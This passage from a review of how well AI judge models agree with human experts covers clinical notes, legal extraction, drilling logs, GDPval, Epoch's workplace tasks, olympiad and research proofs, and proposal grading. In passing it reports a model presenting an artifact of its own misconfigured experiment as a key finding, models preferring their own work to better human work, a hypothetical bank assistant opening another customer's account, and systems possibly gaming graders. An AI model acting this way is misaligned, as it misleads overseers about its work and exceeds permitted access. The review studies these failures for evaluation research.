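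The study also tested graders against physicians. Two physicians independently marked whether an answer met each criterion, and agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. The study then resolved their disagreements to produce trusted labels. All nine graders were stricter than the physicians, as GPT-5 was in the Zanzibar study. Excessive strictness is a safer error than leniency, but it still distorts a benchmark, and training against such a judge could teach a model to meet every criterion literally at the expense of readability.

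The two physicians who reviewed the paper's criteria agreed on whether 93.7% of them were sound, but this is less reassuring than it looks because nearly all of that agreement consists of both saying "no issue". Of the 65 criteria that at least one of them flagged, the published percentages imply that they gave the same rating to only about one. A second reviewer was clearly worth having, since either the problems were matters of taste or each reviewer missed most of what the other saw.

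### When a judge treats medical inference as invention

A study of clinical notes shows how a judge can become far too strict. A doctor's note from an appointment records what the patient said, the examination, the likely diagnosis and the plan. A good note contains things nobody said aloud. For example, the doctor writes "postprandial pain" when a patient describes "pain after I eat", and infers a suspected diagnosis from a pattern of symptoms.

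Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, had a language model write notes from 100 appointment transcripts. A judge model checked every claim in each note against the transcript and marked 35.2% of the claims as invented, while human annotators marked 10.4%. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, so they have an interest in showing that such notes are accurate.

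In the paper's main example, a man has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers. The judge flags "peptic ulcer disease" because the doctor never used the words. It flags the blood pressure drug lisinopril because the patient called it by its brand name, Zestril. It even flags a plan to avoid penicillin, which the patient said he was allergic to, because the allergy appears in a different part of the note.

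These errors came from the prompt, which told the judge to flag anything the conversation didn't directly state, and not from a lack of medical knowledge. The team rewrote the prompt to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician would make. They also gave the judge access to medical reference works to look up terms. The share of flagged claims fell to 9.1%.

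Vachhani and colleagues present this as near parity with people, but they compared only the averages. Suppose a set of notes contains 100 claims, and the annotators flag ten of them. A judge that flags nine claims, none of which the annotators flagged, would have almost the same rate and would be useless. The study needed to report how often the judge and the annotators flagged the same claim. Because the prompt and the reference material changed together, the study also can't show which of them helped.

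The new prompt could easily be too lenient. It tells the judge to mark a claim as invented only when nothing else fits, and the paper gives little evidence that the judge still catches real inventions. The two inventions listed for the example, a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, don't appear in the note printed in the appendix.

That note contains another unsupported claim, which the paper's breakdown leaves out. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, but nobody asked how much he smoked. At two packs a day, the figure would be 30. Doctors use pack-years to decide who should be screened for lung cancer, so the invented number could affect his care. It also looks just like the harmless rewording that the judge should accept under the new prompt.

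## Evidence from law, engineering and other professional work

The pack-year figure in that clinical note would worry only a reader who knew how doctors use it. Lawyers, engineers and designers also reject work over details that other people wouldn't notice. Evidence on whether judge models detect these details is more limited than in medicine, and one of the most detailed legal comparisons covers only 30 documents.

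### One legal expert and 30 documents

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated someone's rights. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a small language model to predict the court's rulings, then used two techniques to extract the passages behind each prediction. They wanted to know whether a legal expert would accept the passages as an explanation, and whether a judge model could replace the expert.

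The study used ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One expert, who knew that the court had found a violation in each case, marked the important passages by hand. The two techniques also selected passages, which made three sets per case, or 30 documents. A second expert, who saw only the passages, judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough on its own to reach that finding.

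The second expert rejected most of the automatic selections. Nine out of ten from one technique failed on both questions, as did seven out of ten from the other. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The first expert had picked whole paragraphs or long unbroken extracts, which did far better.

Three open models from 2024 or earlier then answered the same two questions. The table shows each model's kappa with the second expert, both when the prompt included examples of that expert's assessments and when it didn't.

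| Judge model | Sufficient, no examples | Sufficient, with examples | Supports, no examples | Supports, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

The team also rewrote the expert's brief comments in formal prose, which made little difference. Across all three prompts, seven of the nine kappas for sufficiency were between 0.2 and 0.4, which the paper calls fair agreement, compared with only one of the nine for support.

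None of these numbers is precise enough to rely on. The interval around the best result, 0.40, runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so agreement could be anywhere from barely above chance to well above it. Only two of the 18 intervals lie entirely above zero, both for Llama.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that current open models aren't reliable enough to act as judges in the legal domain. This may be true, but their study can't establish it because it tested only three old models and compared them with one expert. It left out commercial models so that others could reproduce the results. If a second expert had agreed with the first with a kappa of only 0.4, Llama would look as good as a legal expert. The small sample is understandable, since the expert work cost thousands of euros.

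### How far lawyers disagree

The same study shows how much work lawyers need to do before they can apply a standard consistently. Four legal experts wrote the guidelines for the second expert. They labelled three decisions separately, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then did this for three more rounds, with another four, two and three decisions. Much of the discussion was about definitions, including when a passage "supports" a conclusion.

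PRBench, the benchmark of law and finance tasks discussed earlier, is a larger test than the human-rights study, and its judge model did much better. When marking answers against rubrics, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.6), though this figure doesn't separate the lawyers from the finance experts. The rubrics probably account for some of the difference between the two results, because checking whether an answer mentions a particular exception is easier than deciding whether a set of passages justifies a ruling. GPT-4.1 is also a newer and stronger model than the three in the human-rights study.

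Lawyers' labels can also be wrong because a rater used AI to produce them. In *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark of tasks for writing legal briefs, researchers compared ratings by OpenAI's o3-mini with those of domain experts in several small studies. They suspected that some raters had used AI tools. Some of the raters' justifications were generic and didn't refer to anything specific in the text, and others were irrelevant. If a rater passes the job to a language model, the study measures how well two models agree, and the judge may look much better than it is.

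Labels taken from public records can also mislead people without legal training. One earlier dataset of human-rights cases labelled 3,549 training cases as having no violation, but Namazov and colleagues found that only 652 of them belonged in that category. In most of the others, the court had declared the application inadmissible, so it never decided whether there had been a violation. A judge model that correctly distinguished inadmissible cases from those with no violation would score lower against the original labels.

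Lawyers' judgement matters most in open-ended legal writing, but older benchmarks contain little of it. According to *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), only seven of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a well-known legal benchmark, require open-ended answers, and legal professionals had to grade those.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) suggests what a judge model would have to detect in legal writing. Several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examining committee, made up of board members and judges, found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure in the models' written rulings. One comment was that such a ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The committee's remarks are mostly evidence about how models write rulings, not how they grade them. But a judge model that rewards fluent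 legal language would probably pass rulings the committee would have failed.

### Drilling reports and the size of the judge

Oil and gas crews keep a daily log of what they did to a well. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues studied a system that writes sentences for these logs from sensor readings. They asked judge models to score each sentence against the one in the real log, and compared the scores with those of human experts.

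In one example, the real log records that the crew lowered a 12¼-inch steerable drilling assembly from 6,213 to 6,401 feet and "washed down" the last section, which means pumping fluid while lowering the pipe. The generated sentence has a 12½-inch hole, a different type of tool, and depths of 6,250 to 6,350 feet, and it describes the crew as drilling. An engineer would see that almost every detail is wrong, but to an outsider the two entries look alike because they use the same abbreviations and similar numbers.

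The researchers tried three scoring schemes:

| Scheme | What the judge does | Who calculates the total |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Gives one overall score | The judge |
| Weighted criteria | Considers eight criteria with fixed weights | The judge |
| Weighted criteria, external total | Considers the same eight criteria | A separate program |

The main operation carries 50% of the weight, and miscellaneous details, such as a tight hole or lost fluid, carry 6.25%. The judge should skip these details if none appear in the log, so even calculating the total takes several steps. The researchers recommend having a program do the arithmetic, which removes one source of error and shows how each criterion affected the score.

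Larger judges were more consistent with the experts, and the researchers conclude that only models with at least 70 billion parameters could keep track of the technical constraints. Smaller judges failed on numbers and terminology even with the detailed criteria. Instructions based on the experts' annotations worked much better than the simple prompt for large judges, but the structured prompt could make small judges' evaluations worse.

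Benzine and colleagues suggest that clearer instructions can hurt because the structure locks in mistakes on individual criteria. For example, if a small judge model can't distinguish washing down from drilling, it marks the main operation as correct, and the sentence receives half of the available marks. The program adds up the marks correctly, but the total still includes the wrong verdict. A vague overall impression might have produced a more accurate score.

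The 70-billion-parameter threshold is unlikely to last. The much smaller gpt-oss-20B did reasonably well at finding errors in olympiad maths, as described earlier, so a newer small model might manage drilling logs too. Changing the prompt or the way scores were combined also caused large shifts in reliability, even among large judges, and this finding is more likely to last. A team that has checked a judge with one prompt can't assume the result will hold with another.

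### GDPval and industry experts

GDPval is OpenAI's test of office work in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own past work into tasks. Each task comes with an expert's finished work, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other experts from the same occupation compared this with a model's attempt, without being told which was which.

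This kind of grading is expensive. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the main results used nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. That is nearly 2,000 hours of expert time per model, or at least $79,000 at the study's minimum rate of $40 an hour, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It takes the request, any reference files, both pieces of work and a rubric that experts wrote and reviewed, then picks the better piece of work.

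To compare the grader with the experts, the paper gives each verdict a number: 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. If *H* is an expert's verdict and *A* is the grader's, then

agreement = average of 1 − |*H* − *A*|

Two identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a clear preference scores 0.5. The grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%. Both figures compare individual verdicts, so the comparison avoids the unfair baseline that He and colleagues found in software engineering.

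The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from 50%, the grader gains 15.7 points and a second expert gains 20.8, so the grader achieves at most about three-quarters of the expert's improvement over that baseline. Kappa or a similar measure would have made this clearer. Krippendorff's alpha and weighted kappa can both handle ordered scores, although the paper argues that such measures are less directly applicable to them.

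Agreement also depends on which models the grader assesses. It was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell apart from a professional's and rarely better. A grader could score well on these models by always picking the human's work. The average agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well the grader would compare two strong models, which is what most people now need a grader to do.

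### Why OpenAI still recommends experts

OpenAI recommends human grading for GDPval and doesn't consider its automated grader a full substitute. One reason is that the grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Its agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other when it graded work by other companies' models. The paper links this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses, though lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh.

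The other reasons are practical. The grader has no internet access, so it can't assess a task that involves finding music online. It can run only Python code, which ruled out three software tasks. It can display documents incorrectly when a font is missing, and it processes sounds other than speech poorly. The team left out 12 of the 220 tasks because of such problems, so the 65.7% doesn't include them. Leaving them out is sensible for reporting how the grader performs on work it can open, but an employer with a lot of audio or design work should expect worse results.

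Some errors in a document are visible only when the page is displayed. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained black squares where characters should have been, and it had visually inspected only 15% of its work. The squares disappeared when a prompt told it to convert its files to images and check them. A judge model that reads only the text of a PDF could also miss such errors and give full marks to a document that clients would reject.

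Other tests of paid work still use only human graders. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and video. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare every result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

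Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand with the rubrics they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

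The two best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that this is still a fail, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

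One of the failures would be easy for a judge to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about what the models could do. The result would look clear from the write-up alone, so a judge would have to check the settings to see that the output limit had caused it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met its standard for employees on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so grading by hand revealed a large difference that the benchmarks did not show.

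In the November tests, models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious problem if a model has to decide when its own work is ready, or choose between its draft and a colleague's. The model may choose the worse draft because it is biased towards its own work, or because it lacks the judgement that would have helped it write a better one. The human work was better by the standards of one organisation, but those are the standards that matter if that organisation is deciding whether to use the model.

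### Graphic design

Design was one of the most visible differences between Epoch's staff and the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style, but produced a chart so crowded with information that it communicated nothing well. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. A rubric based on whether the chart includes each important fact could easily favour the crowded version.

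Researchers can study such differences with TASTE, a 2026 benchmark of graphic design that is separate from Baig and colleagues' TASTE benchmark of research proposals. Professional designers labelled the design benchmark on nine criteria, so a team can check a judge on each one separately. GDPval's experts gave detailed reasons, but its agreement figure covers only their overall preference, so it can't show whether the grader overlooked a poor layout or misunderstood the content.

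### Which criteria judges handled well

Judges did best when they had something definite to check. GPT-4.1 could apply expert rubrics in law and finance about as consistently as the experts. *DTScribe* (2026), which generates reporting models for digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems), suggests a similar pattern in engineering. Its judge scored the information a language model extracted from technical text, but improvements at that stage didn't consistently improve results at the next one. The paper offers the possible explanation that models are better at checking whether a source supports a statement than at combining several criteria into one quality score. However, the drilling study shows that even a definite check fails if the judge can't interpret the numbers or terms it is checking.

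Relevance and completeness were harder. In the human-rights study, the average kappa across all judges and prompts was 0.22 for whether passages were sufficient and only 0.07 for whether they supported the ruling. The apparently simpler question oddly had the lower figure, though with 30 documents the difference may be due to chance. The question may also be less simple than it looks, since even the four lawyers who wrote the guidelines had to work out what "support" meant.

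Judges may give too much credit for polished prose, which *DTScribe* lists as a possible reason for scores that were "stable yet misaligned". With charts and documents, they may instead give presentation too little weight because they can't see it properly. Telling a judge to ignore style might therefore help when it grades a legal ruling, but would be a bad instruction for grading a slide deck.

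Judges that see only a system's answer are also badly placed to assess how the system reached it. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, drawing on their experience of testing AI systems for financial institutions. Suppose a bank's assistant gives a customer the correct balance but opens another customer's account along the way. A judge that reads only the reply would rightly rate it as accurate and helpful. To find the breach, the judge would need a record of which accounts the assistant opened and a rule specifying which ones it was allowed to open.

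## Evidence from mathematics and scientific research

Mathematical proofs should suit judge models better than almost any other expert work. Every step of a proof is written down, whereas a judge can't tell from a bank assistant's reply which accounts the assistant opened. Mathematicians who disagree about a step can also usually work out who is right, while much other research has no comparable way to settle disagreements.

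### Grading olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) marks each proof from 0 to 7. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs graded by human experts. The judge sees only the problem and the proof, and sorts the proof into one of four groups: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partly correct (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The groups are roughly equal in size, so guessing would score about 25%. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.3%.

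The same paper reports a correlation of 0.93 between human graders and an automatic grader that also runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and was given a reference solution and marking guidelines. The correlation compares the average scores of 14 models across 30 hard problems, not the grades of single proofs. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human checking, not instead of it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that such a grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. It suggests treating a gap between automatic and human grades as a possible sign that a system is gaming the grader.

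*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) measured how often a judge with a reference solution grades a single proof correctly, which neither previous figure shows. It used 200 proofs from the same benchmark and counted a proof as passing if it earned at least 6 points.

| Judge | Agreement with the human pass or fail | Kappa | Cost of 200 gradings |
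|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The two best cheap models did about as well as the expensive ones, probably in part because they had a reference solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), which Grayzel describes as the closest version of the question without references, tested judges on competition proofs and found that smaller models were up to 10% behind in accuracy and up to 25% less consistent. The ranking of the cheap models also varies by dataset, as Gemma was the worst of the three on IMO-GradingBench and the best on another set of 435 graded proofs.

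Requiring all three cheap judges to pass a proof gave the fewest wrong passes. On the full benchmark, this rule wrongly passed 45 proofs and wrongly failed 76, so the human grader had failed about one in seven of the proofs it passed. Many of the 45 wrong passes were less serious errors, because people had given 32 of those proofs a 4 or a 5, and the judges could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7. A judge that rated a proof as mostly right had to choose between 1, which is too harsh, and 6, which is a pass.

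*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two human graders agreed, a figure Grayzel lacks. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should lower the grade by a known number of points. Two experts grading the 48 proofs had a weighted kappa of 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models tested. The experts gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. The test is small, with 48 proofs of six problems, all with planted errors, but it is the best evidence here that experts still grade olympiad proofs more consistently than judge models do.

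### What proof graders miss

Luong and colleagues found that their automatic grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes graded correct but unconventional proofs too harshly. Leniency was the bigger problem on university-level proofs. According to *QEDBENCH* (2026), judges did not give a zero to anything mathematically coherent, even if it was irrelevant to the problem. The judges also marked down solvers who pointed out a problem's false premise, and rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems.

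A strong model can overlook errors that it rarely makes, so its record as a solver is a poor guide to what it will miss as a grader. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 failed to prove 94 problems, most often because it misread the problem or pursued the wrong goal. Faulty reasoning and structural errors, such as an incomplete argument or a reference to the wrong earlier step, accounted for only about 30% of those failures. But they accounted for nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 and a smaller model missed as graders. That share may be high partly because these errors were common in the proofs they graded.

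Judges are also better at rejecting a bad proof than at locating the mistake. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly classified 88.3% of 350 olympiad-style proofs as right or wrong, but its full answer, which had to include the first faulty step of any wrong proof, was correct for only 72.3%. The 16-point gap comes from wrong proofs that it rejected while misidentifying the first faulty step. Adding evidence from formal checks raised the two figures to 93.7% and 81.4%. GPT-4o, an old model, wrote the proofs, so errors by current models may be harder to find.

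Human graders have the same difficulty. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Their overall grades, from 0 to 3, matched exactly in 56.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.40. These graders knew less about each problem than the benchmark's main graders, so the main graders would probably agree more often.

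### Proofs at the research level

Newer judges have done no better on research mathematics. The Ramanujan Challenge asked the public to prove formulas for constants such as π, and received 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna with mathematicians who classified each of 137 proofs as correct, partial or seriously flawed. Together, the three judges matched the mathematicians 66.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50.

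The judges called a flawed proof correct in 7.1% of all their verdicts. The most common human verdict covered 39.4% of proofs, so humans rated at most 39.4% correct and at least 60.6% partial or flawed. The judges therefore passed at most 12% of the partial or flawed proofs (7.1/60.6).

Sorani's team tried to improve the judges with a longer procedure that ran the code, summarised the proof and the code separately, and compared the two summaries before asking for a verdict. False passes fell to 4.9% of verdicts, but the judges rejected more correct proofs and overall agreement fell to 63.3%. The procedure did help with code, where agreement rose from 54.2%, which is no better than always giving the most common verdict, to 63.3%.

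The human verdicts weren't fully independent of AI. The mathematicians read model-written summaries that flagged possible problems, and used OpenAI's Codex to check parts of the solutions. If they accepted a false alarm that the judges also raised, it would count as agreement. The three judge models were also not their developers' strongest.

### How First Proof graded its second round

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could submit solutions, which people discussed on a message board. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* attributes this to solutions that contained crucial mistakes buried in tedious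 calculations and overstated the published results they cited.

For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the systems themselves and graded the output much as a mathematics journal would. They recruited 30 referees, three for each of ten problems. Four systems produced 39 solutions. The organisers replaced the system's name on each solution with a random animal name and sent the solution to two or three referees who were experts in the field. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask each other to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgements.

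The referees gave most weight to correctness and rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. Some weren't sure what counted as a minor revision, so the editors told them to call a revision minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error and that nobody would need to review the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The editors then read the reports and settled on one verdict per solution. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories.

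The referees' comments help explain why the organisers didn't leave the grading to a judge model. AI proofs often covered the routine parts in great detail but gave little argument for the hardest step, sometimes only a claim that it followed from "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result. A grader that found 39 of 40 steps sound might give such a proof a high score, even though the missing step was the reason the problem was hard.

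The third round, in October 2026, scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for declining to answer, so a bad proof could score worse than no proof. This penalty makes sense when an expert has to spend hours finding the flaw. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that an academic system called ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven, with small, easily corrected errors allowed.

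*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) tested another system on the same ten problems and used a language model to compare the system's results with the published answers. The paper rightly describes these grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs. They aren't comparable to the referees' scores, because a system can state the right theorem but prove it badly.

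### Judges that like structure

The quality of a research proposal or a literature analysis is harder to determine. In TASTE, even experienced researchers working alone barely agreed on which proposals were better. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, shows that a judge can be very consistent on such work without agreeing with experts.

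In the study, a language model analysed 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. It produced one version of the analysis from a single prompt and another from a series of structured prompts that told it to identify hidden assumptions, look for what was missing, find patterns and argue the opposing case. Judges from three model families all scored the structured version higher.

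| Judge | Advantage of the structured version |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% to 32.0% |
| GPT-5.2, through Codex | 9.4% to 25.3% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6% to 26.9% |

Four experts then read the analyses without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

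The judges gave the structured version its highest marks for bringing out assumptions, but the experts who preferred the plain version thought these assumptions were obvious. For example, an analysis of diet trials might point out that the trials rely on people reporting their meals honestly. A judge could score that as an insight, though any dietitian would already know it. The study attributes the disagreement to judges rewarding answers that make things explicit, while practitioners value learning something new.

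When judge models from two families chose the better analysis without any scoring criteria, they picked the structured one 96.2% of the time. The criteria therefore didn't cause the preference, but that doesn't prove the preference is wrong. The results from four experts suggest that people in these fields don't share the judges' near-unanimity, but the sample is far too small to show which version most of them would choose.

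### A judge that agreed with experts more than they agreed with each other

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, reached a more favourable conclusion about judges. They had an automated system turn research ideas into experiments and written reports, then recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people compared each of the ten pairs. As the judge, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 also agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

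The judge's 68% agreement with individual experts is close to the maximum, because the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. With five votes on each of ten pairs, a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual experts only 72% to 78% of the time. Artiles and colleagues used the result to justify relying on the judge for their larger comparisons, but ten pairs is a very small sample for that purpose. The interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%, and random guessing would match the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time.

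The two studies are compatible. In one, the same automated system wrote every report, so the two reports in a pair probably had a similar structure, and a preference for structure would rarely have decided the verdict. In the workshop study, structure was the main difference between the analyses. The experts also differed. People recruited for a general background in computing may be less likely than specialists reading about their own field to find an assumption obvious.

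When experts are split, an agreement rate can also hide the fact that a judge always favours one kind of answer. If we count the four experts in the workshop study as four votes on one pair, two are for the plain version, one is for the structured version and one is undecided. A judge that always chose the structured version would agree with one expert in four, or 25%. The experts agree with each other in only one of their six possible pairings, or 17%, so the judge would look better than an expert by the measure Artiles and colleagues used. To detect this, a team has to count how often the judge favours each kind of answer, as well as how often it agrees with people.

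### The same proposal under two prompts

A judge's verdict on a research proposal can depend heavily on how the judge is prompted. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced 1,099 ICLR submissions to their hypotheses and experimental plans, with the results removed. It labeled each one using the conference reviewers' soundness scores, which rate whether the methods could support the conclusions. The team kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed, and left out those with middling scores.

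Twelve models judged each proposal under two prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for a structured assessment. The strict prompt told the model to assume a proposal was weak unless its idea and experiments were clearly strong. The last column of the table gives Youden's J, calculated from the published rates.

| Judge and prompt | Weak proposals rejected | Sound proposals accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
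| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 26.0% | 91.8% | 0.18 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 28.2% | 97.2% | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 66.4% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 64.6% | 74.6% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 0% | 0 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models approved 74% of the weak proposals. The strict prompt cut that to 20%, but the models also rejected most of the sound ones. Average J barely changed, so the strict prompt mostly made the models reject more proposals, without making them better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. But individually, Opus became clearly better and GPT-5.4 became useless, so a prompt that works for one judge may not work for another.

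The original reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, which weakens their labels. Twelve machine learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, one researcher per proposal. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labeled weak. The published percentages imply that the researchers and the original reviewers agreed on about 80% of the 327, with a kappa of about 0.5, so the original labels are far from certain but reflect more than one person's taste.

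The proposals' content did affect the models' judgments. When Ho and colleagues paired 100 sound proposals with experiments that plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was much less reliable on subtler flaws, where a researcher would most want a second opinion.

### When the expert answer is wrong

All the agreement scores so far were calculated as if the human verdict were correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that human verdicts can be wrong even when the humans are world experts and the questions have definite answers. It collects 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a specialist up to a day. It doesn't use a judge model, because the same formula can be written in many forms and a judge might wrongly reject an equivalent one. Instead, each problem supplies values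 for its quantities so that every answer is numerical.

GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49 of 50 (98%), but Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists, recalls in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) that its first score was in the high eighties. The model kept responding that its answers were correct, and when the team went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors deep in their own calculations. A rise from the high eighties to 98% on 50 problems means that about five expert answers were wrong.

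A judge model using the original answers as its reference would have marked Astra's correct answers wrong, and the study would have counted that as agreement with experts. Errors in the labels limit how high an accurate judge can score. Suppose experts mislabel ten of 100 answers. A judge that is right about all 100 agrees with the experts on 90, while a judge that repeats eight of their mistakes and makes none of its own agrees on 98. The less accurate judge therefore scores higher, and the problem grows as models become more capable than the people who write the labels.

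Such cases need a third check that doesn't rely on either side. In mathematics, this can be a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a case in which the expert was right. A reviewer advised the author of a long number theory paper to formalise the argument in Lean, and doing so exposed a gap in the proof. When Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, several independently written checkers accepted it within a day, without a journal referee. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that takes far less work than reading the whole proof.

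In physics, the check could be a numerical simulation, or a new derivation by someone who has seen neither answer. If the experts review their own work, as they did in *TheoPhysEval*, they should have to identify the exact faulty step so that others can confirm it. Otherwise, they might concede an error only because the model's answer sounds confident.

Another language model is a weaker tie-breaker. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 disputed olympiad proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human grader on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its decision often depended on a narrow point, such as whether a pupil may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The organisers should answer that question because it concerns the contest's rules.

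The third check should also cover some answers on which the model and the expert agree. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reviewed 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, out of 202 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewers blamed the benchmark for 86 failures, the grader for four and the model for eight. Leaving out those 86 questions raised the model's average score from 47% to 79%. Most of that rise is probably justified, but the reviewers had looked only at failures, so any question where the model matched a wrong answer in the key still counted as a success.

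## Finding the cause of a disagreement and acting on it

In the allergy example, the judge passed 30 of the 40 answers that the dietitians rejected. If further checks confirm that the dietitians were right, the remedy depends on why the judge was wrong. A judge that treats whey as safe needs a reference answer, but one that prefers neat paragraphs may already have that information and need a different prompt. A team can test for each of the causes below by changing one thing and rerunning the judge, though several causes may be present at once.

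### The judge can't answer the question

Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out the right answer itself. If it gets this wrong, it will reject correct answers and accept ones that share its mistake.

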